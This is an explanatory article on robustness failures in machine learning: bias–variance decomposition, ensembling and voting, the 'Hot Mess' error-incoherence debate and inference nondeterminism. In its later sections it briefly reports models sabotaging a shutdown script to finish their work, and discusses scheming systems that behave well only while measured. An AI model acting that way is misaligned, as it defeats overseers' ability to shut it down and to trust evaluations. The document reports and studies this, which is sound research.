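# Types of robustness failure in machine learning systems

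## What robustness means and three ways to lack it

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a system keeps performing well when its inputs, its circumstances or its own random choices vary. Researchers study it because systems that do well in their developers' tests often do worse in use. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, give the example of a program that detected diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists during its development. In a field study in Thailand, poor lighting in the clinics left it unable to grade many of the eye photographs.

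### Learning from examples

An ordinary program follows instructions that a programmer wrote, while data largely determine how a learned system behaves. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) names this as one of two differences that matter most when engineers try to certify learned systems for aircraft, trains and cars.

Suppose a school district wants software that marks essays pass or fail. The developers collect essays that teachers have already marked. They choose a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure runs the essays through the model, compares each output with the teacher's mark, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the model reproduces most of the teachers' marks. Nobody writes down what makes an essay good, so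 the model ends up using whatever patterns in the essays were associated with a pass.

A model that reproduces marks it was trained on may simply have memorised them, so developers split their data at random before they start. They use a training set to adjust the weights and a validation set to choose between versions of the model, and they hold back a test set until the end. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

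What the developers would like to know is how often the model will err on essays it has yet to meet. Call the pattern of how often each kind of essay and correct mark occurs the distribution, P. Nobody can compute the error rate over all of P, so developers use an estimate:

*test error = wrong marks on the test set ÷ size of the test set ≈ chance of a wrong mark on a new essay from P*

If a model marks 90% of 1,000 test essays correctly, its true accuracy on P is probably within about two percentage points of that. This margin assumes that the test essays and future essays are drawn independently from the same P, or are "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). If next year's essays come from a different distribution, the margin no longer applies to them, and nobody can tell this from the test score.

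"The same distribution" is a hard condition to meet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two standard image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, copying the original procedure as closely as they could. They used the same image sources, took ImageNet photographs from a similar period, and gave labellers the original instructions. Accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 83% to 72%. These drops are too large to be due to chance, which would change a score on 10,000 test images by only about a point.

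The newer models tended to lose less accuracy than the older ones. Since they had also been tuned the most, this is evidence against the idea that years of tuning against the old test sets had inflated the scores. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images. The models are old by now, and the percentages don't describe current ones. But even though the researchers tried hard to reproduce the original distribution, the drop in accuracy was large enough to cancel roughly five years of progress on ImageNet.

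A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data a model is trained on and that of the data it receives in use. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) describes a typical case, in which a model is trained on data from patients at a few hospitals and is then used at many.

The same limits apply to language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce text, usually choosing each word partly by chance. An agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, so it can plan and carry out a task with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" for such systems, meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict performance in the real world.

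### What a claim of robustness has to specify

Researchers have been surprisingly casual about defining robustness. Freiesleben and Grote found no entry for "robustness" in the indexes of three highly influential machine-learning textbooks. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as "behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances", without specifying which circumstances. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, complain that the lack of a standard definition makes studies hard to compare. Their own working definition covers accuracy, factuality, safety and fairness under almost every kind of variation, and it is hard to see what test could establish whether a system meets it.

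Freiesleben and Grote offer something more exact. They treat robustness as a relation, so that nothing is robust on its own. First there is a target, the thing that should stay stable, which is usually the system's performance in use. A claim of robustness then has to state what varies, over what range it varies, and how much loss is tolerable. Write T for performance under the original conditions, T(m) for performance after someone makes the change m, R for the range of changes, and α for the tolerance. The system is robust if

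*the distance between T and T(m) is at most α, for every m in R.*

Calling a model robust is vague without specifying what changes and how much performance may drop. "This essay marker is robust" could mean that its accuracy falls by less than two points when students make twice as many spelling mistakes, or by less than twenty points when the essay topic changes. A vendor might mean the second while a headteacher has the first in mind, and both would be using the term correctly. The acceptable loss depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote would allow much less in a model that supports clinical decisions than in a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

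In *Machine Learning Robustness*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) use nearly the same definition but allow only the input data to vary. This is too narrow for language models, which can give two different answers to an identical question. Because the input has not changed, their definition would not count this as a robustness failure. Freiesleben and Grote allow variation in anything that comes before the target in building and running the model, which includes the system's own random choices.

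Robustness requires good performance as well as stability. An essay-marking program that fails every essay is perfectly stable but useless. For this reason, Ben Braiek and Khomh treat good performance on data like the training data as necessary for robustness, though not sufficient. A common measure of robustness, accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, doesn't require good performance, so a program that marks 50% of essays correctly both before and after the change gets a perfect score of 1.

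### Natural and adversarial variation

Researchers call variation natural when it occurs without anyone trying to make the system fail. For example, clinics buy new cameras, patient populations change, or a virus mutates until its old symptoms no longer identify it. Variation is adversarial when it comes from an opponent looking for a change that will make the system fail. Freiesleben and Grote mention a coloured patch that disabled part of the vision system of self-driving cars when placed in a scene, and noise too faint for people to see that led a model to classify moles as malignant.

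A system can pass many tests with natural variation and still fail on the first input an attacker designs. Snow covers a traffic sign regardless of which parts of the image the classifier depends on, whereas an attacker searches for those parts.

The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Students who discover that long words earn passes will use more of them, and Freiesleben and Grote describe loan applicants who make small financial transactions to raise their credit scores. These people are not trying to break the system, but they change the data by responding to it.

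### Three essay markers with the same score

Now take three systems. Each marks 1,000 essays pass or fail, and each agrees with the correct mark 90% of the time.

| | Wrong marks | Where they fall | On a second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | about 100 | anywhere; each essay has a 10% chance of a wrong mark | mostly different essays |
| System B | 100 | essays in one dialect, all marked too low | the same 100 essays |
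| System C | 100 | 45 among 900 essays from schools like its training schools, 55 among 100 from unfamiliar schools | depends on how the system works |

A teacher who uses System A will notice the problem if she submits the same pile twice. About 180 of the 1,000 marks will change. About 90 will go from wrong to right and about 90 from right to wrong, so a student who fails has good reason to ask for the work to be marked again.

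Running System B a second time will not reveal its fault or help a student who appeals, because the second run reproduces the first exactly. Teachers will think the software is flawless unless their students write in the dialect, in which case they will see competent essays fail repeatedly.

System C is 95% accurate on essays from the schools it learned from, which is better than advertised, but only 45% accurate on essays from unfamiliar schools, about the same as a coin toss. Its overall accuracy therefore depends on the mix of schools. If the district expands until half the essays come from unfamiliar schools, overall accuracy drops to 70%, even though the software hasn't changed.

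A single score cannot separate these cases because it only counts errors. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. They tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 and ran each task five times. (With five runs, about 41% of System A's essays would get at least one mark that disagreed with the others, so its inconsistency would show quickly.) They found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, while capability had risen rapidly. The study covers just two benchmarks, so its findings may not apply to agents in general, but its practical advice seems sound. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to someone who checks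 its work, but may be unacceptable when it acts alone.

Under Freiesleben and Grote's definition, each essay marker lacks robustness to a different kind of change. System A's mark on a given essay can change when only the system's random choices vary. System B's accuracy falls when the dialect changes but the quality of the writing does not, and System C's accuracy falls when the school changes.

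### Average and worst case

Whether System C counts as robust depends on whether we average over all the essays or look at the unfamiliar schools separately, a choice people often leave unstated. Suppose the district will tolerate a drop of ten points from the 95% at the familiar schools. System C passes when averaged over all 1,000 essays, where the drop is five points, but fails badly at the unfamiliar schools, where the drop is fifty.

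Freiesleben and Grote's condition must hold for every change in the range, so it is a worst-case standard, but many published measures are averages. For example, Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a widely used measure for image classifiers that averages error over a set of image corruptions at five levels of severity.

An average is reasonable when the mix of cases is known and steady and the errors are about equally harmful. It is a poor guide when an opponent chooses the cases, because the opponent will not choose average ones. It also misleads when a few errors cause most of the harm. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look excellent on average.

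Every system fails a worst-case standard if the range of changes is wide enough. Testers also can't try every change in a large range, so the worst case they report is usually only the worst they found.

### Other ways to divide failures

Failures can also be grouped by intent, rather than into scattered errors, errors that lean one way, and errors on unfamiliar data. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), from a group at Microsoft and Harvard, lists eleven intentional failures, which an attacker causes, and six unintentional ones, including distribution shift. This division suits security teams, who need to know whether they have an adversary. It does not distinguish between the essay markers, because they all fail unintentionally, and none of the six unintentional failures describes a system whose answers change from run to run.

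Delseny and colleagues sort errors by where they arise in training. The best function the model can represent may be wrong, the training data may be too small a sample to find that function, or the search may stop before reaching it. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and use "robustness" only for stability when conditions change. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) keeps those four and adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory.

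The three types of failure that the essay markers illustrate can overlap, because one concerns whether an error repeats, another which way it leans, and the third which inputs it occurs on. If System B's dialect was rare in its training essays, its errors lean one way and also occur on unfamiliar data.

System C is harder to classify because its description answers only the question about inputs. Suppose that 55 of the 100 essays from unfamiliar schools deserved to pass. A system that failed all 100 would get 45% right on every run. A system that assigned marks at random would score about the same, but its marks would change from run to run. To find out which kind of system it had bought, the district would have to run those 100 essays several times and check whether the wrong marks were mostly passes or fails.

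## Splitting error into a consistent part and a scattered part

If the district ran each essay through the software several times, it could calculate the bias and variance of the marks. Bias is the difference between the software's average mark and the correct mark. Variance measures how widely the marks scatter around their average. The average squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance, so the district could work out how much of the software's error is consistent and how much is scatter.

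### Squared error

Suppose the software gives each essay a score instead of a pass or fail. Let t be the correct score, F the score on one run, and F̄ the average of F over all runs. The error on one run has two pieces:

*F − t = (F − F̄) + (F̄ − t)*

Squaring both sides gives

*(F − t)² = (F − F̄)² + 2(F − F̄)(F̄ − t) + (F̄ − t)²*

Now average over the runs. The middle term vanishes, because F̄ − t is the same on every run and F − F̄ averages to zero. This leaves

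*average of (F − t)² = (F̄ − t)² + average of (F − F̄)²*

or, in words, mean squared error equals bias squared plus variance.

Say the correct score is 10 and five runs give 12, 14, 13, 11 and 15. Their average is 13, so the bias is 3 and its square is 9. The runs differ from 13 by −1, 1, 0, −2 and 2, and the squares of these differences average 2, which is the variance. The errors are 2, 4, 3, 1 and 5, and their squares average 11, which is the squared bias plus the variance.

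Often nobody knows the correct score exactly. If teachers disagree about an essay, the recorded score is t plus some noise, which averages zero and has a variance of σ². The same algebra then gives a third term, as Adlam, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences*, set out:

*expected squared error = bias² + variance + σ²*

If teachers' scores for this essay scatter around 10 with a variance of 1, the software's expected error against a randomly chosen teacher is 12. Improving the software cannot remove the 1 that comes from the variance in teachers' scores, which researchers call irreducible noise. Many studies assume this noise is zero. Under that assumption, if a benchmark's answer key contains a mistake, a model that always answers that question correctly appears to have a consistent error.

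### Probabilities

Classifiers and language models often output a probability for each possible answer, and researchers tend to measure the error of these systems with cross-entropy instead. For each possible answer c, let y[c] be 1 if c is correct and 0 otherwise, and let f[c] be the probability the system gives to c on one run. The cross-entropy error, CE(y, f), is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

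The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities, q, is from another, p:

*D(p‖q) = sum over c of p[c] × log(p[c] ÷ q[c])*

It is zero only when the two are identical. The decomposition also needs a central prediction, f̄. To find it, average log f[c] over the runs for each answer, undo the logarithm, and rescale the results so that they sum to 1. Then

*average of CE(y, f) = D(y‖f̄) + average of D(f̄‖f)*

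The D(y‖f̄) term plays the part of bias squared, and the average of D(f̄‖f) plays the part of variance.

Suppose an essay deserves a pass, and the software gives "pass" a probability of 0.9 on one run and 0.5 on another. With natural logarithms, the errors are 0.105 and 0.693, which average 0.399. The central prediction for "pass" is 0.75, slightly above the ordinary average of 0.70. The consistent part is −log 0.75, or 0.288, and the scattered part is the remaining 0.112.

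### Which randomness?

Both formulas average over runs without specifying what changes from one run to the next. A developer might retrain the model on different essays, a user might reword the request, or the same model might answer the same request again with new random choices and perhaps some variation from the hardware.

The choice of what to average over can turn bias into variance. The model in the example gives scores that average 13, with a variance of 2. Suppose the developer trains a second model on a different sample of essays, and its scores average 7 with the same variance. A school that owns either model sees a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 2. A developer who averages over both models sees an average score of 10, so the bias is zero and the variance is 11, which equals the school's total.

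Adlam and colleagues prove that, in general, holding a source of randomness fixed overstates bias and understates variance by the same amount, which is 9 in this example. Textbook treatments usually average over retraining, which suits someone choosing a training method. A customer has only one trained model, so an error that arose by chance during training is a permanent bias for them.

Rewording can be separated out too. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven current language models for probabilities that ought to fit together. For example, a model might estimate the chance that a news report is true. In separate calls it would estimate the chance that the source is careful, and the chance that the report is true if the source is careful or careless. The separate estimates imply an answer to the original question, and Potash measured the gap between that and the model's direct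 answer, in units called log-odds. (Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.)

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap of 0.26. Potash then asked some of the questions in three wordings. Most of GLM's gap was scatter, and its persistent part was only 0.11, which could be zero given the margin of error. Gemini's persistent part was 0.28. Averaging over several wordings should therefore reduce GLM's gap a good deal, but Gemini's answers would still contradict each other.

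### Averaging and voting

An ensemble combines several models, or several answers from one model, by averaging or voting. If E answers are independent and come from the same distribution, their average has the same bias as a single answer but only 1/E of the variance:

*expected squared error of the average = bias² + variance ÷ E*

In the essay example, averaging five answers reduces the error from 11 to 9.4. Averaging a thousand would still leave it just above 9. When the answers share errors, as different models' answers often do, the variance falls more slowly.

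When models output probabilities, the effect of ensembling on the bias term depends on how the ensemble averages them. *Ensembling over Classifiers* (Gupta, Smith and colleagues, 2022) shows that averaging the logarithms of the probabilities leaves the bias term unchanged, whereas averaging the probabilities themselves can raise or lower it. For the essay with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, a large ensemble that averages probabilities gives 0.70 instead of 0.75, so the bias term rises from 0.288 to 0.357. If the essay had deserved to fail, the bias term would have fallen from 1.386 to 1.204. Total error falls in both cases. In the paper's experiments with image classifiers, the bias term fell, which may be one reason ordinary ensembles work as well as they do.

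Voting follows different arithmetic. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, independently each time. A majority of three is right if all three votes are right or exactly two are:

*p³ + 3p²(1 − p)*

For p = 0.8 this is 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6%. For p = 0.4 it is 0.064 + 0.288, or 35.2%. So the vote helps a system that is usually right and harms one that is usually wrong. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as the number of votes grows, the probability that the majority chooses the likelier answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

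Putting a system's overall accuracy into this formula would be a mistake. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) stresses that repeated calls on one question share that question's chance of success. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of being right on half the questions and a 40% chance on the rest, so its overall accuracy is 60%. Three votes raise its accuracy to 62.4% and five raise it to 63.0%. Accuracy then declines, which a test with only three or five votes would not reveal. With 17 votes it is slightly lower than with one, and with unlimited votes it would be 50%.

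Having more than two possible answers can help a weak system, since a correct answer with 40% of the votes beats three wrong ones with 20% each. But it can also spread the votes so widely that no answer gets many. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) reports a trial on 1,500 clinical cases with over 100 possible diseases, in which a majority vote of 20 beat the best single model by only 1.8 percentage points.

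### Error-incoherence

The decomposition has lately become part of an argument about how advanced AI will go wrong. One long-standing fear is that a very capable system will competently pursue a goal its makers did not intend. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, ask whether such systems might instead fail erratically, without pursuing any stable goal. They treat consistent error as a sign of the wrong goal and scattered error as a sign of the "hot mess", and they measure the balance between them:

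*error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error*

Both totals cover all the questions in a set. A value of 0 means all the error is consistent, and a value of 1 means it is all scatter.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and a system gets an item right with probability p. Its mean squared error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence on that item is p. Error-incoherence is therefore 0.9 for an essay that System A marks correctly 90% of the time, and 0 for a dialect essay that System B always marks incorrectly.

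Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 or earlier. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about safety-relevant attitudes, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. They kept each model fixed and collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt.

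Their clearest result is that error-incoherence rose with reasoning length, the amount of text a model generates before it answers. This held across the models and tasks when they grouped questions by average reasoning length. Harder questions usually get longer reasoning, so they also split each question's samples at that question's median reasoning length. The longer samples had clearly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

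Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions but higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions also rose with model size for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3.

They also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, which moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which they interpret as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably. The analogy is looser than it looks, because the models always chose the most likely next digit, so a given starting point always led to the same path. The variance here is therefore scatter across starting points rather than across repeated attempts at one task.

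Hägele and colleagues tested ensembling using 320 answers from o4-mini per GPQA question. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to ensemble size, up to ensembles of 32, while bias stayed the same. They add that an agent often can't use ensembling because it can't undo an action and try again.

They conclude that advanced AI on complex tasks will probably fail inconsistently, more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. They would therefore give relatively more attention to badly specified training goals, which can still produce consistent errors.

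### Does scatter grow with model size?

Critics first objected to the word "incoherence". RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, pointed out that a model with tiny errors counts as highly incoherent if most of that error is variance, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as coherent. One of the paper's authors conceded in the discussion that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, replied that the measure concerns only the make-up of errors, and the authors revised their wording to say so.

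*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, October 2026) extended the objection by scoring invented sets of answers with the original code. The table shows the results for nine answers to a three-option question where A is correct. The last column applies the squared-error form to the same counts.

| Answers A / B / C | Error-incoherence, KL form | Error-incoherence, squared-error form |
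|---|---|---|
| 8 / 1 / 0 | 1.000 | 0.889 |
| 1 / 8 / 0 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 4 / 3 / 2 | 0.997 | 0.578 |
| 3 / 3 / 3 | 0.940 | 0.500 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum score, and one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 0.125. The KL form produces these extreme scores because each sample is a single letter, which the code treats as a nearly certain prediction. The central prediction then puts almost all its weight on the most common answer. If that answer is correct, the bias term disappears and all the error counts as variance.

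This quirk is only part of the problem. In the squared-error column, the effect is weaker for the middle cases, but the model that is nearly always right still scores far higher than the one that answers at random. That result comes from the definition, not a programming mistake, because the definition measures only how inconsistent a model's errors are, and the rare errors of the nearly-always-right model are inconsistent. This makes the measure a poor guide to how erratic a model is overall.

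Error-incoherence also tends to rise as models improve. For single-letter answers, Graham and colleagues show that the score for a whole question set is roughly the number of samples that depart from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. For example, a small model might answer 100 questions ten times each. It always gives the same wrong answer to 40 of them and is right eight times in ten on the other 60, so 120 answers depart from its usual answer and 520 are wrong, for a score of 0.23. A larger model always gives the same wrong answer to only five questions and is right nine times in ten on the other 95, so 95 answers depart from its usual answer and 145 are wrong, for a score of 0.66. The larger model changes its answer less often, but its error-incoherence is nearly three times as high.

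Something like this seems to have happened in the real data. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, Graham and colleagues compared the smallest and largest models in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They used four other measures:

- the entropy of the answers, which is zero when all samples agree and grows as they spread over more options
- how often two samples disagree
- how often a sample differs from the model's usual answer
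- how often a model fails a question it usually gets right

All four fell with size in every family, and they did so on GPQA as well.

Hägele and colleagues do not appear to have answered this re-measurement publicly. In an earlier reply to RobertM, Sohl-Dickstein defended the size result by saying that two of three settings showed a robust link between intelligence and error-incoherence. But one of the two is the synthetic optimizer, and the other is a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. Neither measures scatter in a language model's answers. The evidence still supports the narrow claim that, on some hard question sets, scatter makes up a larger share of a bigger model's remaining errors. But bigger models are less erratic on the same data, which contradicts the broader impression that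 they are more erratic.

### Does scatter grow with reasoning length?

The result on reasoning length is better supported. Graham and colleagues compare models of different sizes, and the mechanism they describe raises the score when accuracy improves, but accuracy gets worse on questions with longer reasoning. If total error and the share of it that is variance both rise, variance itself must have grown, and Hägele and colleagues' separate plots of bias and variance show that it did. Their comparison within questions also supports this, because accuracy there hardly changed.

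The cause is less clear. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that for many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning can justify only one or two of the options, while a longer chain can justify more. Longer samples would then scatter more even if the model reasoned equally well throughout. The comparison within questions can't rule this out. The cause may not matter to someone who only needs to know when to expect scattered answers, but it matters a great deal for predicting future systems.

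In Potash's newer results, reasoning length did not predict how well a model's probabilities fitted together, either across the seven models or across rewordings of the same question. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens (word fragments) per answer, and three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200. These results don't contradict Hägele and colleagues, since Potash measured a model's agreement with itself, but they suggest that longer reasoning need not increase every kind of inconsistency.

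### Variation without incoherence

Graham and colleagues also argue that a perfectly coherent system can give varying answers. One reason is that the question may be ambiguous, so different samples reflect different readings. They cite experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work, which looks like self-preservation. Most of the resistance disappeared when other researchers made clear in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority.

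The system may also be indifferent between the options. When researchers forced models to choose which country's citizens to save, the models picked each country with some probability. When another team added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. A forced choice can therefore make a lack of preference look like inconsistency. Some of Hägele and colleagues' safety questions also force a choice. In one example, Sonnet 4 switched between options A and B on almost every sample when asked about being disconnected, and indifference could produce the same pattern.

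To reduce both problems, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, open-ended questions with either high stakes or a clear-cut answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They sampled each model 20 times per question, and another language model grouped the answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from two different groups. They then computed the entropy across the groups, in nats.

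Sixteen mainstream models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06 nats, equivalent to about 1.06 equally common positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions. Narrow finetunes, which are models given extra training on one small kind of example, were much less consistent. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged 0.89 nats. When asked who it was, it gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers, whereas the original GPT-4.1 gave one. This inconsistency is a problem for researchers who use such finetunes as stand-ins for coherently misaligned AI. Two of the most erratic finetunes had also lost 16 and 20 points on a mathematics test, so some of their inconsistency may come from lost ability, but other finetunes were incoherent without any such loss.

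In a smaller test, Graham and colleagues separated the effect of framing from scatter. They asked 20 factual questions in three ways each, for instance neutrally, with the offer of a tip, and with a threat. If G is the group an answer falls into and V is the framing, the total spread divides as

*H(G) = I(G; V) + H(G | V)*

Here H(G) is the entropy of all the answers pooled, H(G | V) is the scatter, or average entropy within one framing, and I(G; V) is the spread that appears only when the framings are combined. Spread is tied entirely to framing if a model always answers yes to a tip and no to a threat, and is entirely scatter if it answers yes half the time under both. Wherever the models showed appreciable spread, scatter was several times larger than the part tied to framing.

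These results show that mainstream models rarely contradict themselves on clear questions. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the results can't show much more, because they designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions. The questions also resemble the ones developers train their models to answer consistently. For the mainstream models, the researchers switched reasoning off or set it low, so the test didn't measure scatter after long reasoning, where Hägele and colleagues found the most.

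### From test errors to advanced AI

Consistent error on these tasks is mostly not a fair stand-in for pursuing a wrong goal, but the forecast that advanced AI will fail erratically also depends on assuming that it is. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question on every run has a mistaken belief or a gap in its training, and neither has to involve a goal. RobertM makes a related objection about the synthetic optimizer, where the small models' bias comes from a lack of ability.

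The disagreement is sharpest over a system that hides its aims. Sohl-Dickstein argues that the framework covers such a schemer, because consistently causing an outcome nobody wanted would count as bias. RobertM observes in a comment that a schemer could look "incoherent" but friendly while anyone was measuring it. RobertM's point is stronger, because a system that behaves well in every test and badly elsewhere adds nothing to the bias recorded in tests. A low share of bias in test errors is therefore not evidence that a system isn't scheming.

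Sohl-Dickstein's more general defence rests on scaling laws, which are measured trends in error as models grow and often extrapolate reliably from toy systems to capable ones. Sohl-Dickstein therefore expects measured relationships between kinds of error to be a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments. That is a fair reason to measure how errors divide, but the trend with model size is inconsistent even by the paper's own account, which leaves little to extrapolate. The paper's revised summary calls the link with longer tasks the "most robust finding". This finding is of more immediate use, because someone who runs an agent on long tasks should expect some failures to differ from one attempt to the next, and should plan for cases where the agent gets only one attempt.

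## Different answers to the same input

If System A gives the same essay two different marks, something other than the essay caused the difference. The system may pick words partly by chance, the server may do its arithmetic in a different order each time, or the developer may have retrained the model between the two markings.

### Choosing words by chance

A language model writes one token, meaning a word or part of a word, at a time. It computes a score z for every token it could write next, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

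*p[i] = exp(z[i] ÷ T) ÷ sum over j of exp(z[j] ÷ T)*

T is the temperature. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, so the top-scoring token gets most of the probability. A high temperature narrows the gaps and makes the other tokens more likely.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent choosing its first step after a refund request. The four options have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The last column of the table can be calculated from the probabilities in the other columns.

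| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask a question | Deny request | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% | 24% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% | 53% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 68% |

The formula would divide by zero at a temperature of zero, so software instead picks the top-scoring token every time, which researchers call greedy decoding. The agent above would then always look up the order.

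Developers often choose a higher temperature because greedy decoding can make text repetitive, and a brainstorming tool is not much use if it always offers the same ideas. The randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. The text therefore stays the same if the seed, the model, the prompt and the arithmetic all stay the same.

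A different token matters more in an agent than in a chatbot, because the agent acts on it. In one run, the agent looks up the order and finds that the parcel never arrived, while in another it escalates the case without checking. The two runs then continue with different information. Hydari and Iqbal also point out that a seed controls only the model's own sampling. If someone updates the order database between two runs, the same query can return a different result.

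### Rounding and server load

It would be natural to expect identical answers at a temperature of zero. In practice they can still differ, and the reason is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the total of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits:

*(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000 + 4 = 1000*

*1000 + (4 + 4) = 1000 + 8 = 1010*

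In the first line, each 4 disappears when the computer rounds 1004 to 1000. In the second, the computer adds the two 4s first to get 8, then rounds 1008 to 1010. Three digits is a fair example because bfloat16, a number format that many language models use, keeps between two and three significant digits.

In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He shows that a popular explanation for why the order changes is mostly wrong. The explanation was that the many cores of a graphics chip (GPU) work at once and finish in an unpredictable order. But repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time.

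He traces the problem to batching. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together, as a batch. A large batch has enough work for each core to do whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces, gives them to different cores, and adds up the partial totals. The batch size therefore affects the order of addition, and it depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which a user cannot see or control.

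The resulting differences are tiny and usually change nothing, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) reports a case where a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, but on another hardware set-up gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% for the same question. Greedy decoding picks "know" in the first case and "have" in the second, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that word.

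In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities directly on four small models. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably with the batch, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. They infer that the effect also matters at temperatures above zero. It probably does, but it adds little to the randomness the developer has already chosen. With the same random draws, a shift of one percentage point in a token's probability changes about one choice in a hundred.

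### How much do the answers move?

Horace He gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different responses. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 runs. At the 103rd token, the runs diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found the same pattern with ordinary chat requests to a smaller model. They ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in varying batches. The two responses to a request typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

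A model can word its response differently and still give the same answer. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, changing only how many problems the server received at once.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where the text changed | 790 | 484 |
| Problems where the final answer changed | 33 | 16 |
| Lowest and highest accuracy | 93.7% and 94.0% | 94.6% and 94.9% |

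Server load determines which answer a user gets on each of the 33 problems, but accuracy moved by only 0.3 points because answers that went from right to wrong nearly cancelled those that went the other way. Someone comparing overall scores would conclude that server load makes no difference.

Yuan and colleagues report much larger swings. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The worst case was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model (one that writes out long working before it answers) on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, which is fewer than three questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point.

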